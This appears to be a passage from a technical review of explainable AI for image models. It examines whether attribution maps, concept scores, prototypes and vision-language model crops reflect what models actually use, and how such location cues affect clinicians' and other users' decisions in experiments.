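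Pertuz and colleagues conclude that the best system draws on large areas of the breast and not mainly on the lesion. That is plausible, since other researchers have predicted future breast cancer from measurements of the whole breast. But the conclusion assumes that the Grad-CAM maps are faithful, which the study didn't test. The study also provides little evidence that successful detection relies on context, because all four systems performed poorly. The best had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.69, far below the 0.95 its developers had reported on other data, and the other three were between 0.53 and 0.57.

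The brain scans used by Akter and colleagues show a similar pattern but suggest the opposite interpretation. Their baseline network recognised 94.9 per cent of pituitary tumours, but the map's peak lay inside the tumour in only 7.1 per cent of those scans. In this dataset, cues outside the tumour that indicate its type include the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy. A network that relies on these cues has learned a shortcut, whereas one that considers tissue across the whole breast may be using medically sound evidence. Because the map falls outside the outline in both cases, telling them apart requires an experiment, such as covering the tumour, and a judgement about whether the other evidence would still be present at another hospital.

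People may also be poor judges of what is relevant. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a photographed scene by their importance for recognising it. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other participants then saw the segments one at a time, and they needed more segments to recognise the scene in the human order than in an order computed from a neural network. Scoring the network against an outline of the object would have penalised it for including the context that helped.

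### Whose outline?

The method of collecting a human map affects the result. Researchers can record where people look instead of asking them to mark what matters. In another study that Müller's group review, the gaze of people telling apart two similar bird species located the distinguishing feature more precisely than attribution maps did. Gaze is also biased, partly because people tend to look towards the centre of an image. Centre bias can therefore improve a map's match with gaze in two ways, because objects tend to be near the centre and people tend to look there anyway.

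Experts also disagree about where a lesion is. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, independently draw boxes around 856 confirmed cancers. They sorted the cases into four levels by how well the corners of the boxes agreed. The maps of two AI systems matched the radiologists' boxes most closely at the highest level of agreement, and less closely at each lower level. Both systems were also better at detecting the cancers on which the radiologists agreed.

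A low score on a hard case partly reflects the difficulty of the case. If two experts' boxes have an IoU of 0.5, a map that reproduces one expert's box exactly will score only 0.5 against the other's. Agreement between experts is a fairer standard than a perfect score, which is why a human benchmark like the one for chest X-rays is useful.

Datasets differ in how people outline regions. *Look at What Matters* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, compares three collections of retinal photographs and finds that the marked areas differ substantially in size. The researchers also widened the outlines by up to 12 pixels without changing the maps. Scores for maps with concentrated peaks were more sensitive to this change, because the wider outlines included places where those maps had no response. Differences in outlining can therefore change a method's ranking even if its maps stay the same.

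### Training a model to agree

If a model relies on the wrong part of an image, a developer can try to train it to use the right part. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with outlines of the main object. At every tenth training step, the method divides each image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when hidden. If the most important region lies outside the outline, a penalty reduces that region's support for the answer. A second penalty limits how much later regions outside the outline can add. The penalties apply only to images that the model already classifies correctly and confidently.

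On one set of photographs, this training raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 41 to 56 per cent, and the share of maps pointing at the object from 45 to 56 per cent. The improvement extended to Grad-CAM, which the training had not used for this network. The share of Grad-CAM maps pointing at the object rose from 38 to 49 per cent.

The researchers also used the same outlines in a simpler procedure, which blanked out the backgrounds of some training photographs and used no maps. It also reached 56 per cent accuracy. Averaged over three networks and two datasets, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the map-based training and 67.6 per cent with the simpler procedure. Most of the ResNet's gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the outlines, whichever way the training uses them.

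Agreement can also rise while the classifier gets worse. In the same experiments, an older method that suppresses map values outside the outline raised a vision transformer's pointing score from 87 to 91 per cent on the second dataset, but cut its accuracy from 79 to 70 per cent. The transformer may have been using the background to help it classify images correctly.

Chen's group state that agreement between map and outline does not prove that the model relies on the outlined region. Large receptive fields are one reason the map could match the outline while the model relies on something else. Suppose a developer trains the pneumonia classifier to keep its Grad-CAM map dark in the corner with the metal letter. Each cell over the lung can also receive information from that corner, so the network could learn to detect the letter in those cells. The map would move to the lung, but the classifier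 would still depend on the letter. Penalties based on hiding real pixels, like those in *Where Not to Learn*, make this harder, though a network might still learn to treat partly hidden images differently from whole ones.

An explanation method can also be tuned towards human outlines without changing the classifier. Qiu compared a localisation method called PACE with ordinary class activation maps on chest X-rays, and measured what the classifier responded to using occlusion on a 16-by-16 grid. On all three networks, PACE agreed better than the class activation maps with radiologists' boxes when the criterion for overlap was loose, but agreed less with the classifier's measured responses. Qiu therefore calls PACE a localiser, not an explanation, and recommends the class activation map to anyone who wants to know why the model predicted a finding.

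### Disagreement as an alarm

Defenders of these comparisons can accept all this and still argue that a map in the wrong place is a useful warning. Simple arithmetic supports them, at least for photographs with large boxes. Suppose a map's peak falls inside the box 98 per cent of the time when the model relies on the object, and 61 per cent of the time, the chance rate, when it relies on something else. A peak inside the box then multiplies the odds that the model relies on the object by 0.98/0.61, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. A peak outside it multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.39, which cuts them by a factor of about 20.

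For small findings on X-rays, if the map's peak hits the finding 57.5 per cent of the time when the model relies on it and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, a hit raises the odds that the model relies on the finding almost sixfold. A miss only about halves those odds, because the map is often misplaced even when the model relies on the finding. The sixfold figure assumes that the map peaks at random when the model relies on something else. If it tends to peak on conspicuous anatomy anyway, a hit is weaker evidence.

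Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such an alarm works in a hospital. A new patient's X-ray has no hand-drawn outline around the finding, so they used software to mark the chest and measured how strongly each map concentrated on it. They then tested whether this measure helped to identify wrong diagnoses, using 303,768 decisions per network from sites in the United States and Vietnam. There were many errors to detect, because between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the networks reported were false positives.

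The maps hardly helped to distinguish correct reports from wrong ones. For the CNN at the training hospital, a correct report had a more concentrated map than a wrong one 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62 per cent, but the classifier's confidence was higher for a correct report than for a wrong one 69 per cent of the time. Adding the map to a warning system based on confidence changed this measure by between −2.3 and +0.5 percentage points for reported findings. The worst result was for the CNN in Hanoi. The system had learned at the training hospital that reports with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right.

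Fewer than 3 per cent of the CNN's reports had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, so an automatic alarm that checks whether a map stays on the chest would seldom have sounded. A map can also be on the lung while the diagnosis is wrong. This is strong evidence against such an alarm, but weaker evidence about whether a radiologist could catch an error by looking at the highlighted spot and seeing nothing there.

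Maps may be more useful for monitoring many patients over time than for judging a single case. When Chapagai's group applied the CNN to images from Stanford instead of the training hospital, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. A monitoring system could detect such a shift without anyone drawing outlines. But the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, so neither an increase nor a decrease reliably indicates a problem. A hospital that notices a shift still has to check a sample of the diagnoses.

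## Tests of where concepts, prototypes and text are grounded

An explanation made of concepts can mislead users about location even though it contains no map. For example, a bird classifier may output "red beak" because it identified the species from the wings and learned to associate that species with red beaks. The concept is correct, but the classifier might output it even if the beak were blue. Prototypes and written reasons can mislead users in a similar way, because the box or crop that a user sees may have had little effect on the answer.

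### Correct concepts, misplaced maps

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues published *CBM-Bench* in November 2026 to test concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict an image's class from scores for named concepts. They trained six designs on three collections of photographs in which the parts of each bird, animal or object are outlined. Five of the six got 95 to 99 per cent of the concepts right on every collection.

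The researchers then computed an attribution map for each concept score and measured its EPG, the share of the map's positive score inside the outlined part. The table gives the range over the six designs for three kinds of map.

| Map | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

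On Pascal-Part, at least 90 per cent of the positive attribution falls outside the part that the concept refers to, whichever map one uses. But the test relies on an attribution map, so a low EPG can mean either that the CBM used the wrong region or that the map shows the region it used inaccurately. On birds, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM raises the EPG of every design, though the models are unchanged.

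The higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges. If the bird is sharp and the background blurred, this moves the score onto the bird. The ranking of designs also depends on which map is used. The rankings from Grad-CAM and gradient × input have a correlation of −0.03 on birds and −0.37 on Pascal-Part.

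The size of the parts also affects the scores. Each cell of the Grad-CAM maps covers 32 by 32 pixels. If an animal's eye is 16 pixels wide and high, a map that evenly highlights exactly the right cell has an EPG of only 0.25. The drop in scores from birds to Pascal-Part is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on worse regions on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps are often too broad and cover the whole object instead of the part.

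The same benchmark produced a stronger result that does not depend on maps. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts as yes-or-no values identifies the class in only about 12 per cent of images. The three CBMs that pass on graded scores or vectors reached 71 to 75 per cent, so most of their accuracy must come from leakage, which is class information hidden in those scores or vectors. The three that pass on only yes-or-no values leaked almost nothing and reached 9 to 10 per cent.

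However, preventing leakage doesn't ensure that a concept is located in the right part of the image. On birds, the Grad-CAM maps of the yes-or-no designs had an EPG of 0.34 to 0.38, within the range of the other designs.

### Giving a blue jay a yellow crown

Changing the attribute in the image avoids the dependence on maps. If a CBM bases its "yellow crown" score on the crown, giving a blue jay a yellow crown should raise that score and lower the score for "blue crown". *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 such images, covering 33 species.

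When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, an image generator tends to draw the normal blue one. The researchers therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator easily draws with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions wherever the two were similar, loosening this link towards the end. They discarded the second image and used a vision-language model and human reviewers to remove failures. In the finished set, people recognised the new attribute 94 per cent of the time.

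Alshami and colleagues ran this test on their six CBMs. The models predicted the new, visible attribute in 28 to 34 per cent of images and the old attribute, which was no longer there, in 39 to 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the models recognise the species and then output its usual list of concepts.

The usual training labels encourage this. In the standard bird dataset, developers often give every photograph of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. Bader and colleagues found that attributes on these species lists matched the labels of individual photographs in only 57.5 per cent of cases. Training on the lists therefore doesn't penalise a network for ignoring what is visible in a particular photograph. Using labels for each photograph only partly fixed the problem, because the models reported the missing attribute less often but also reported the new one less often.

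Ordinary concept accuracy hides the problem because most concepts are absent from most birds. One of the CBMs tested by Bader's group detected the new attribute in only 0.4 per cent of the edited images, but its concept accuracy on normal photographs was 79 per cent, which a model can achieve by nearly always answering "absent".

The best CBM in that study was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It detected 45.7 per cent of the new attributes and reported the old ones in only 12.8 per cent of images. In the later benchmark, the corresponding figures for a CEM were 32.6 and 47.7 per cent, so a model's design is a poor guide to how it will behave. The two groups probably trained their CEMs differently, since accuracy on normal photographs was 81 per cent in one study and 96 per cent in the other.

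Models trained on much larger collections did better but still made the same kind of error. Bader's group had CLIP and similar models choose from a list of attributes. The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8 per cent of images, against 9.3 per cent by chance and 92.4 per cent for people. The models also chose the old attribute two to three times as often as chance. Many CBMs take their concept scores from CLIP to save the cost of labelling, so they may inherit this weakness.

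The test shows that a concept score doesn't follow the visible attribute, but it doesn't identify which region the score follows instead. The images are also artificial, so a network trained on photographs might handle them poorly, although people had no difficulty with them.

### Hiding the part that a concept names

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested location more directly in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present, such as the tail for "white tail". A CBM respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect the concept score, and they measure this in three ways.

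Locality leakage is the effect of the worst possible change. With *g<sub>j</sub>(x)* for the score of concept *j* and *R<sub>j</sub>* for its local region, software searches for the altered image *x′* that moves the score most while leaving the region untouched:

$$\max_{x'\,:\;x'=x \text{ inside } R_j}\ \big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

The result is averaged over all concepts. Despite the similar name, it does not measure the leakage of class information described above.

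Locality intervention instead compares the image with other real images that have the same label for the concept but differ in other respects, and takes the largest difference in the concept's score. This keeps the test realistic, but the images also differ inside the concept's region. A pale red beak and a bright red one may get different scores for "red beak" even if the network uses only the beak.

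Locality masking measures how much a concept's score changes when part of the image is hidden. Hiding the concept's own region should change a well-grounded score a lot, while hiding the region of an unrelated concept should hardly change it.

The first test used artificial images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the rest of the image gives no information about the shape at a given position. A CBM with seven layers predicted every concept correctly. Hiding the relevant shape changed its concept scores by 0.50 on average, while hiding another shape changed them by only 0.05. Yet its locality leakage was 1.0, the maximum, so a deliberate change elsewhere in the image could turn a confident "triangle" into a confident "not a triangle". Locality leakage measures the worst case, which ordinary images may seldom trigger.

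On photographs of birds, the CBM failed the milder test as well. The researchers hid each body part by blacking out the pixels that were closer to it than to any other part and within 30 per cent of the image's width from the part's centre. Hiding the relevant part shifted the concept score by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part shifted it by 0.107. In one example, the model's answer for tail colour stayed the same when the tail was hidden. On everyday scenes, where the concepts are whole objects such as bowls, the shifts were 0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

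Newer designs responded less to both kinds of mask in bird images. The shifts were 0.035 and 0.034 for CEM, and 0.008 and 0.007 for a probabilistic CBM. Raman and colleagues see some promise in these designs, but a smaller response to irrelevant masks is an improvement only if the response to relevant masks remains large.

Correlations between concepts explain much of this. If birds with a white chest nearly always have a white tail, a network can predict the tail from the chest. Raman's group prove how accurate such a prediction can be. Suppose the network already knows some other concepts perfectly, and *s* of their values each serve as a cue to the tail's colour. Each cue is present in at least a share *β* of images and is wrong in at most a share *α* of the images in which it is present. A predictor that never uses the tail can then achieve an error of

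$$\varepsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

If the cues occur independently, the last term is the chance that none is present. With twelve cues that are each present in 30 per cent of images and wrong in 5 per cent of those, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7<sup>12</sup>, or about 6 per cent. The network could reach a concept accuracy of 94 per cent without using any pixels of the tail.

In some photographs, a branch hides the tail but the label still gives its colour, so the network can answer correctly only from the rest of the bird. A CBM for chest X-rays could similarly learn to infer fluid around the lungs from an enlarged heart, because very sick patients often have both. It would then be wrong about patients who have one without the other. Training on more varied combinations of concepts helps, and in the experiments it reduced the locality intervention measure on all three sets of images.

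The nearly equal shifts on birds show that the network doesn't need the part that the concept names, though it may still use that part. If the tail and the chest are each enough to predict the tail's colour, hiding either one will change little. Occlusion can miss both the metal letter and the clouded lung for the same reason. Filling the hidden area with an average colour instead of black led to the same conclusion.

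### Concepts added to a finished classifier

A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a trained classifier. Each concept score can be divided exactly among the grid cells, as in class activation mapping, so the resulting map is less open to the objection that the attribution method misrepresents the calculation.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, made such maps for bird photographs. They highlighted the highest-scoring twelfth of the image for the most important concept and checked whether it contained the centre of the matching body part. It did in 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent expected by chance. When they highlighted half of the image, it contained the centre in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The maps therefore contain very little information about where the body part is. For "grey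 leg" on one nuthatch, the map covered the whole bird.

Even when the classifier named the right species, the concept ranked most important was present in only about 55 per cent of images. Some of the absences may not be errors, because Aysel and colleagues measure importance by multiplying the concept's score by its weight for the class, and two negative numbers give a positive product. "White throat" could therefore top the list for a bird with a black throat because its absence supports the species. A user who sees only the concept's name would still get the impression that the bird has a white throat.

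### Prototypes and the pixels outside the box

The box a prototype network draws can leave out pixels that influenced the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues measure this influence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

For each test photograph of a bird, the software finds the prototype with the strongest match and draws that prototype's box. It then alters only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match. If the match depended only on the content of the box, its strength would not change.

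The box shift is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the alteration. Moving a box sideways by about 14 per cent of its width gives a shift of 24 per cent. The match drop is the percentage of the original similarity lost. The second figure in each table cell is for the same design after retraining with the researchers' remedy.

| Model | Box shift (%) | Match drop (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
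|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

Before retraining, changes outside the box reduced ProtoPNet's match by almost a quarter. On average, 13.5 more prototypes from other species then matched the photograph better than the original prototype did. ProtoTree's match fell much less, but its accuracy dropped by 12 percentage points, from 82.5 per cent on the unaltered photographs. ProtoPool's box moved the most, although its match fell only moderately. A box can move even when the best match barely weakens, if another cell was already almost as similar to the prototype.

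TesNet did best from the start. Removing the special terms from its training made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues attribute its stability to calculating similarity from projections onto the prototype instead of distances. The underlying network also affects the result. ProtoPNet's match drop was only 7 per cent with VGG16, probably because VGG16 has smaller receptive fields than the ResNet-34 used for the table.

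As a remedy, the software runs each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted area blacked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. It also covers random rectangles in some training images with grey or noise. The second run adds about 40 per cent to the training time. For TesNet, using only the random rectangles worked best.

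These results show how much the surroundings can influence a match under deliberate attack, which may be far more than they did in the original photograph. Some of the improvement may also come from general resistance to altered pixels, which would raise the scores even if the network still used the whole bird. A test with ordinary changes, such as a different natural background, would help to separate this resistance from better localisation.

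Pixel-grounded prototypes, described earlier, address the same problem by changing how prototypes are displayed instead of how the network is trained, but they are informative only in networks with small receptive fields.

### Crops that a model zooms into

Some vision-language models enlarge part of an image before they answer a question about it. The crop looks like evidence for the answer, and researchers can test whether it is by replacing it. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including their own, FaithTWI, on questions about small objects in detailed photographs. They replaced each model's first crop with either one centred on the object or a random one that didn't contain it, then checked whether the model's next lines of text reported the object as visible.

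| Model | Denies a visible object (%) | Reports an absent object (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTWI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes reported the object almost every time, so its text about the crop contained practically no information. CodeV made the opposite error, even though its developers had explicitly rewarded it for zooming into the right region. So a model can crop the right region and still misread it. In one example, all three models still gave the right final answer.

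The final answers seldom needed the crops. The three models zoomed in on part of the image for more than 94 per cent of questions, but this raised their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points compared with answering from the whole image, and sometimes lowered it. Zooming could have helped on some questions and done harm on others, since these figures are averages.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, took finished chains of reasoning from DeepEyes and PixelReasoner and replaced each image crop with a region that barely overlapped it, keeping the written reasoning the same. Accuracy hardly changed. It changed much more when they kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the text.

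They conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence, but this experiment alone can't establish that. A model might zoom in on a sign, write "the sign is red" and answer "red". If researchers then replace the crop but leave the sentence, the model can still copy the answer from its own text. The original crop may have mattered because it led the model to write that sentence. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem, because a model that doesn't zoom has no such sentence to copy. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the crops did little to help these models on these questions. All three are small open models and much stronger ones exist, so the rates may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

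Training is a plausible explanation, because a model that can answer a question from the whole image is rewarded whether or not it reads the crop. As Zhao's group repeated the training of DeepEyes, which rewards correct answers, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while the rate at which it reported absent objects rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent.

For FaithTWI, the researchers therefore selected questions that the model answered better when given the right crop, and they updated the selection as the model improved. They also rewarded the model for answering without zooming when it didn't need to zoom. Accuracy on the test photographs rose from 78.5 per cent for the original model to 90.1 per cent. The training data also included images in which software had hidden the evidence, where the correct response was that the question had no answer. This probably taught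 the model to recognise missing objects directly, so the result doesn't show that selecting questions was enough by itself.

Liu and colleagues propose a different reward, for crops that contain enough information to answer the question and as little else as possible. Such crops should be more useful to a person checking the answer. If the crop alone is enough for a correct answer, it contains the evidence, but the model may not have used that evidence.

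The annotation rules in *R^2* (2026) make a similar distinction. A crop counts as necessary only if it reveals a relevant detail that was hard to see in the original image or in earlier crops. Neither a correct answer nor pointing at the correct region proves that the crop helped. If a model zooms in on a large, obvious opacity in an X-ray, the crop may be a good illustration without being needed for the diagnosis.

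Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such tests. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy was 6.3 to 14.1 percentage points higher than a visual grounding score in eight models. This gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. Models of the same size with fairly similar accuracy differed by up to 10.8 points in grounding, which is more informative.

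Boxes that a model writes beside its answer need a separate test, because the model doesn't receive an enlarged copy of their contents. For objects whose location is known, *Where To Look?* (2026) measures how much each image patch affects the model's output and correlates this with the patch's overlap with the box around the object. The same method could use the model's own box instead. A simpler test is to cover the area inside the box, ask the question again, and compare the result with covering an equally large area elsewhere. In a chest X-ray, for example, if the model still answers "pneumonia" when the boxed lung is covered but not when the corner with the metal letter is covered, the box may correctly mark the disease, but it doesn't show why the model gave that answer.

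## Experiments on how location affects people's decisions

A box on an image may help a radiologist, who can check the marked spot for disease, even if the box doesn't show why the model gave its answer. It may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Only experiments on people can establish which effect is stronger. If doctors do better with AI advice and a heatmap than alone, the advice may account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of location, researchers have to give some people the advice with a location and others the same advice without one.

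### Boxes drawn by radiologists

In 2022, researchers tested the effect of boxes on 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. After examining an X-ray, the physician saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system. One group saw it with a box around the region the diagnosis was based on. The other group saw it beside a typical X-ray of the same condition, with a note that the system had found the two images similar. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong.

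The AI system did not exist, and radiologists prepared the advice, drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a location, and a hospital can't use it to judge whether Grad-CAM or any other method would put the box in the right place.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
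| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians with boxes did better by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was widest for findings that are easy to overlook, presumably because a box helps most when the abnormality is hard to find. For a rib fracture, 64 per cent were right with a box and 46 per cent with a typical X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, the figures were 97 and 80 per cent. For a collapsed right lung, both groups reached 97 per cent.

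When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses in each group were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. This comparison is less precise because there was less wrong advice. If we treat every answer as independent, the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point loss with boxes to a 6-point gain.

The study also can't show how much the boxes helped, because nobody saw the diagnosis without an explanation. Part of the 7.5 points could come from typical X-rays distracting people.

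Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and about 23 seconds on advice with a typical X-ray. The researchers combined speed and agreement in a measure of trust, which is high when a physician quickly adopts the advice and negative when they quickly depart from it. Boxes raised this measure whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it, and warn that boxes could make AI errors more harmful.

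That interpretation is plausible, but the measure can't distinguish a physician who skips the check from one who checks faster because the box shows where to look. However, physicians with boxes did not reject wrong advice more often than the others, as they should have if boxes only sped up checking.

### The same advice with and without a location

Unlike the box experiment, *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw a heatmap. Workers in an electronics factory judged whether products had defects, and radiologists judged whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

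This is the best evidence that adding a location to an AI's advice can help people more than the advice alone. Heatmaps suit these tasks well because a defect or lesion is usually compact and in one place, and an experienced person who looks there can often tell whether it is present. If the heatmap highlights an intact part of the product, the worker has a reason to overrule the AI.

Medical geneticists did not benefit in the same way. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 of them to label 18 photographs of faces with one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". The geneticists answered once alone and again with help from an AI model. Eighteen geneticists saw only the model's probabilities, while the other 13 also saw an attribution map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

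| AI's prediction | Change in accuracy, probabilities only | Change in accuracy, with maps and region scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The maps brought no significant improvement, but with so few participants, a real benefit or harm of several points could have gone undetected. The contrast with the factory still makes sense, because a geneticist examines the eyes, nose and mouth anyway, and the map doesn't show what about them affected the model's output.

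The maps may have affected confidence more than diagnosis. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.41 with maps and 0.30 without them, on a scale from −2 to 2. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 with maps and 0.06 without them. Both differences favour the maps, but geneticists with maps still followed wrong predictions about as often as those without.

In a larger trial, reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 readers from ten countries examined 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in each of three sessions. They worked alone in one session, with the AI's prediction in another, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan in the remaining one. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult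 scans that showed bleeding.

The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results. Fifty of the readers were radiologists. The AI gave correct advice in 80 per cent of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. With that improvement, a reader who is right 80 per cent of the time unaided would be right 88 per cent of the time, because odds of 4 to 1 would become about 7.4 to 1.

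That figure compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it includes whatever readers gained from the prediction, not just the effect of the annotations. The evidence that the annotations themselves helped is the drop in wrongly rejected advice. Readers also rated annotated advice as slightly more useful, by 0.12 points.

The trial's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. Which error does more damage depends partly on the AI's accuracy. Suppose readers reject 10 per cent of correct advice and accept 30 per cent of wrong advice. With an AI that is right on 80 scans out of 100, they make 8 errors by rejecting correct advice and 6 by accepting wrong advice. If the AI is right on only 60, those numbers become 6 and 12. Annotations that make people more willing to agree are therefore more valuable with an accurate AI.

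Annotations did not clearly save time either. Correct annotated advice shortened the reading by 1.8 seconds compared with reading alone, but the difference was not significant. Checking a marked region takes up some of the time the mark saves.

Boxes can also come from a network designed to show which parts of an image contribute to its score. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They worked alone, then with the model's prediction and confidence, then with up to 12 boxes added. The boxes marked the patches that contributed most to the model's score and matched the size of its effective receptive field, so they reflected the model's calculation more closely than boxes drawn by an expert. The paper reports faster and more accurate screening, but three of the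 six ophthalmologists were among its authors. The participants were also warned that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users would be.

### When the advice or the map is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a heatmap that exposes a shortcut protects users from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read about patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients, the clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over.

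| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But the heatmaps clearly did not give most clinicians the protection one might expect from seeing that a model relied on irrelevant parts of an X-ray.

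Jabbour's experiment suggests that a map highlighting the shortcut, such as the metal letter, is not enough on its own. The clinician still has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable and diagnose the patient without relying on it. A clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis may instead assume that the AI has detected something that people miss.

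A developer who examines a model before release has more time, but may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues inserted shortcuts into images and trained models on them. They evaluated attribution maps, concept scores and rankings of training images. None was effective at detecting a shortcut that the user did not already know about, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

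A developer who suspects that the metal letter is a shortcut can check for it directly, but one who doesn't has to work out which of many bright areas is a problem.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported an earlier experiment in which participants decided whether faulty image classifiers were fit for use. They relied mainly on the predicted labels rather than the attribution maps. The maps are of little use as a warning if people look at them only after the labels have convinced them that the classifier works.

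Heatmaps can also lower accuracy directly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. They answered first without help, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66 to 58 per cent with the heatmap and rose to 72 per cent with the verdict, both significant changes. The paper's table of individual results gives 63, 59 and 70 per cent, so the harm from the heatmap may have been smaller.

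The AI had performed well on its own test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its errors can't fully explain the result, because even when the AI was right, the heatmap left people's accuracy unchanged at 49 per cent, while the verdict raised it to 63 per cent.

The likely reason is that participants saw the heatmap without the AI's prediction. Grad-CAM highlights something in a normal X-ray too, so participants had to guess whether a bright patch over the wrist meant that the AI had found a fracture there or that it had judged the wrist to be healthy. In the other medical experiments, people saw the location together with a prediction, so Rainey's result applies more to maps shown alone than to location in general.

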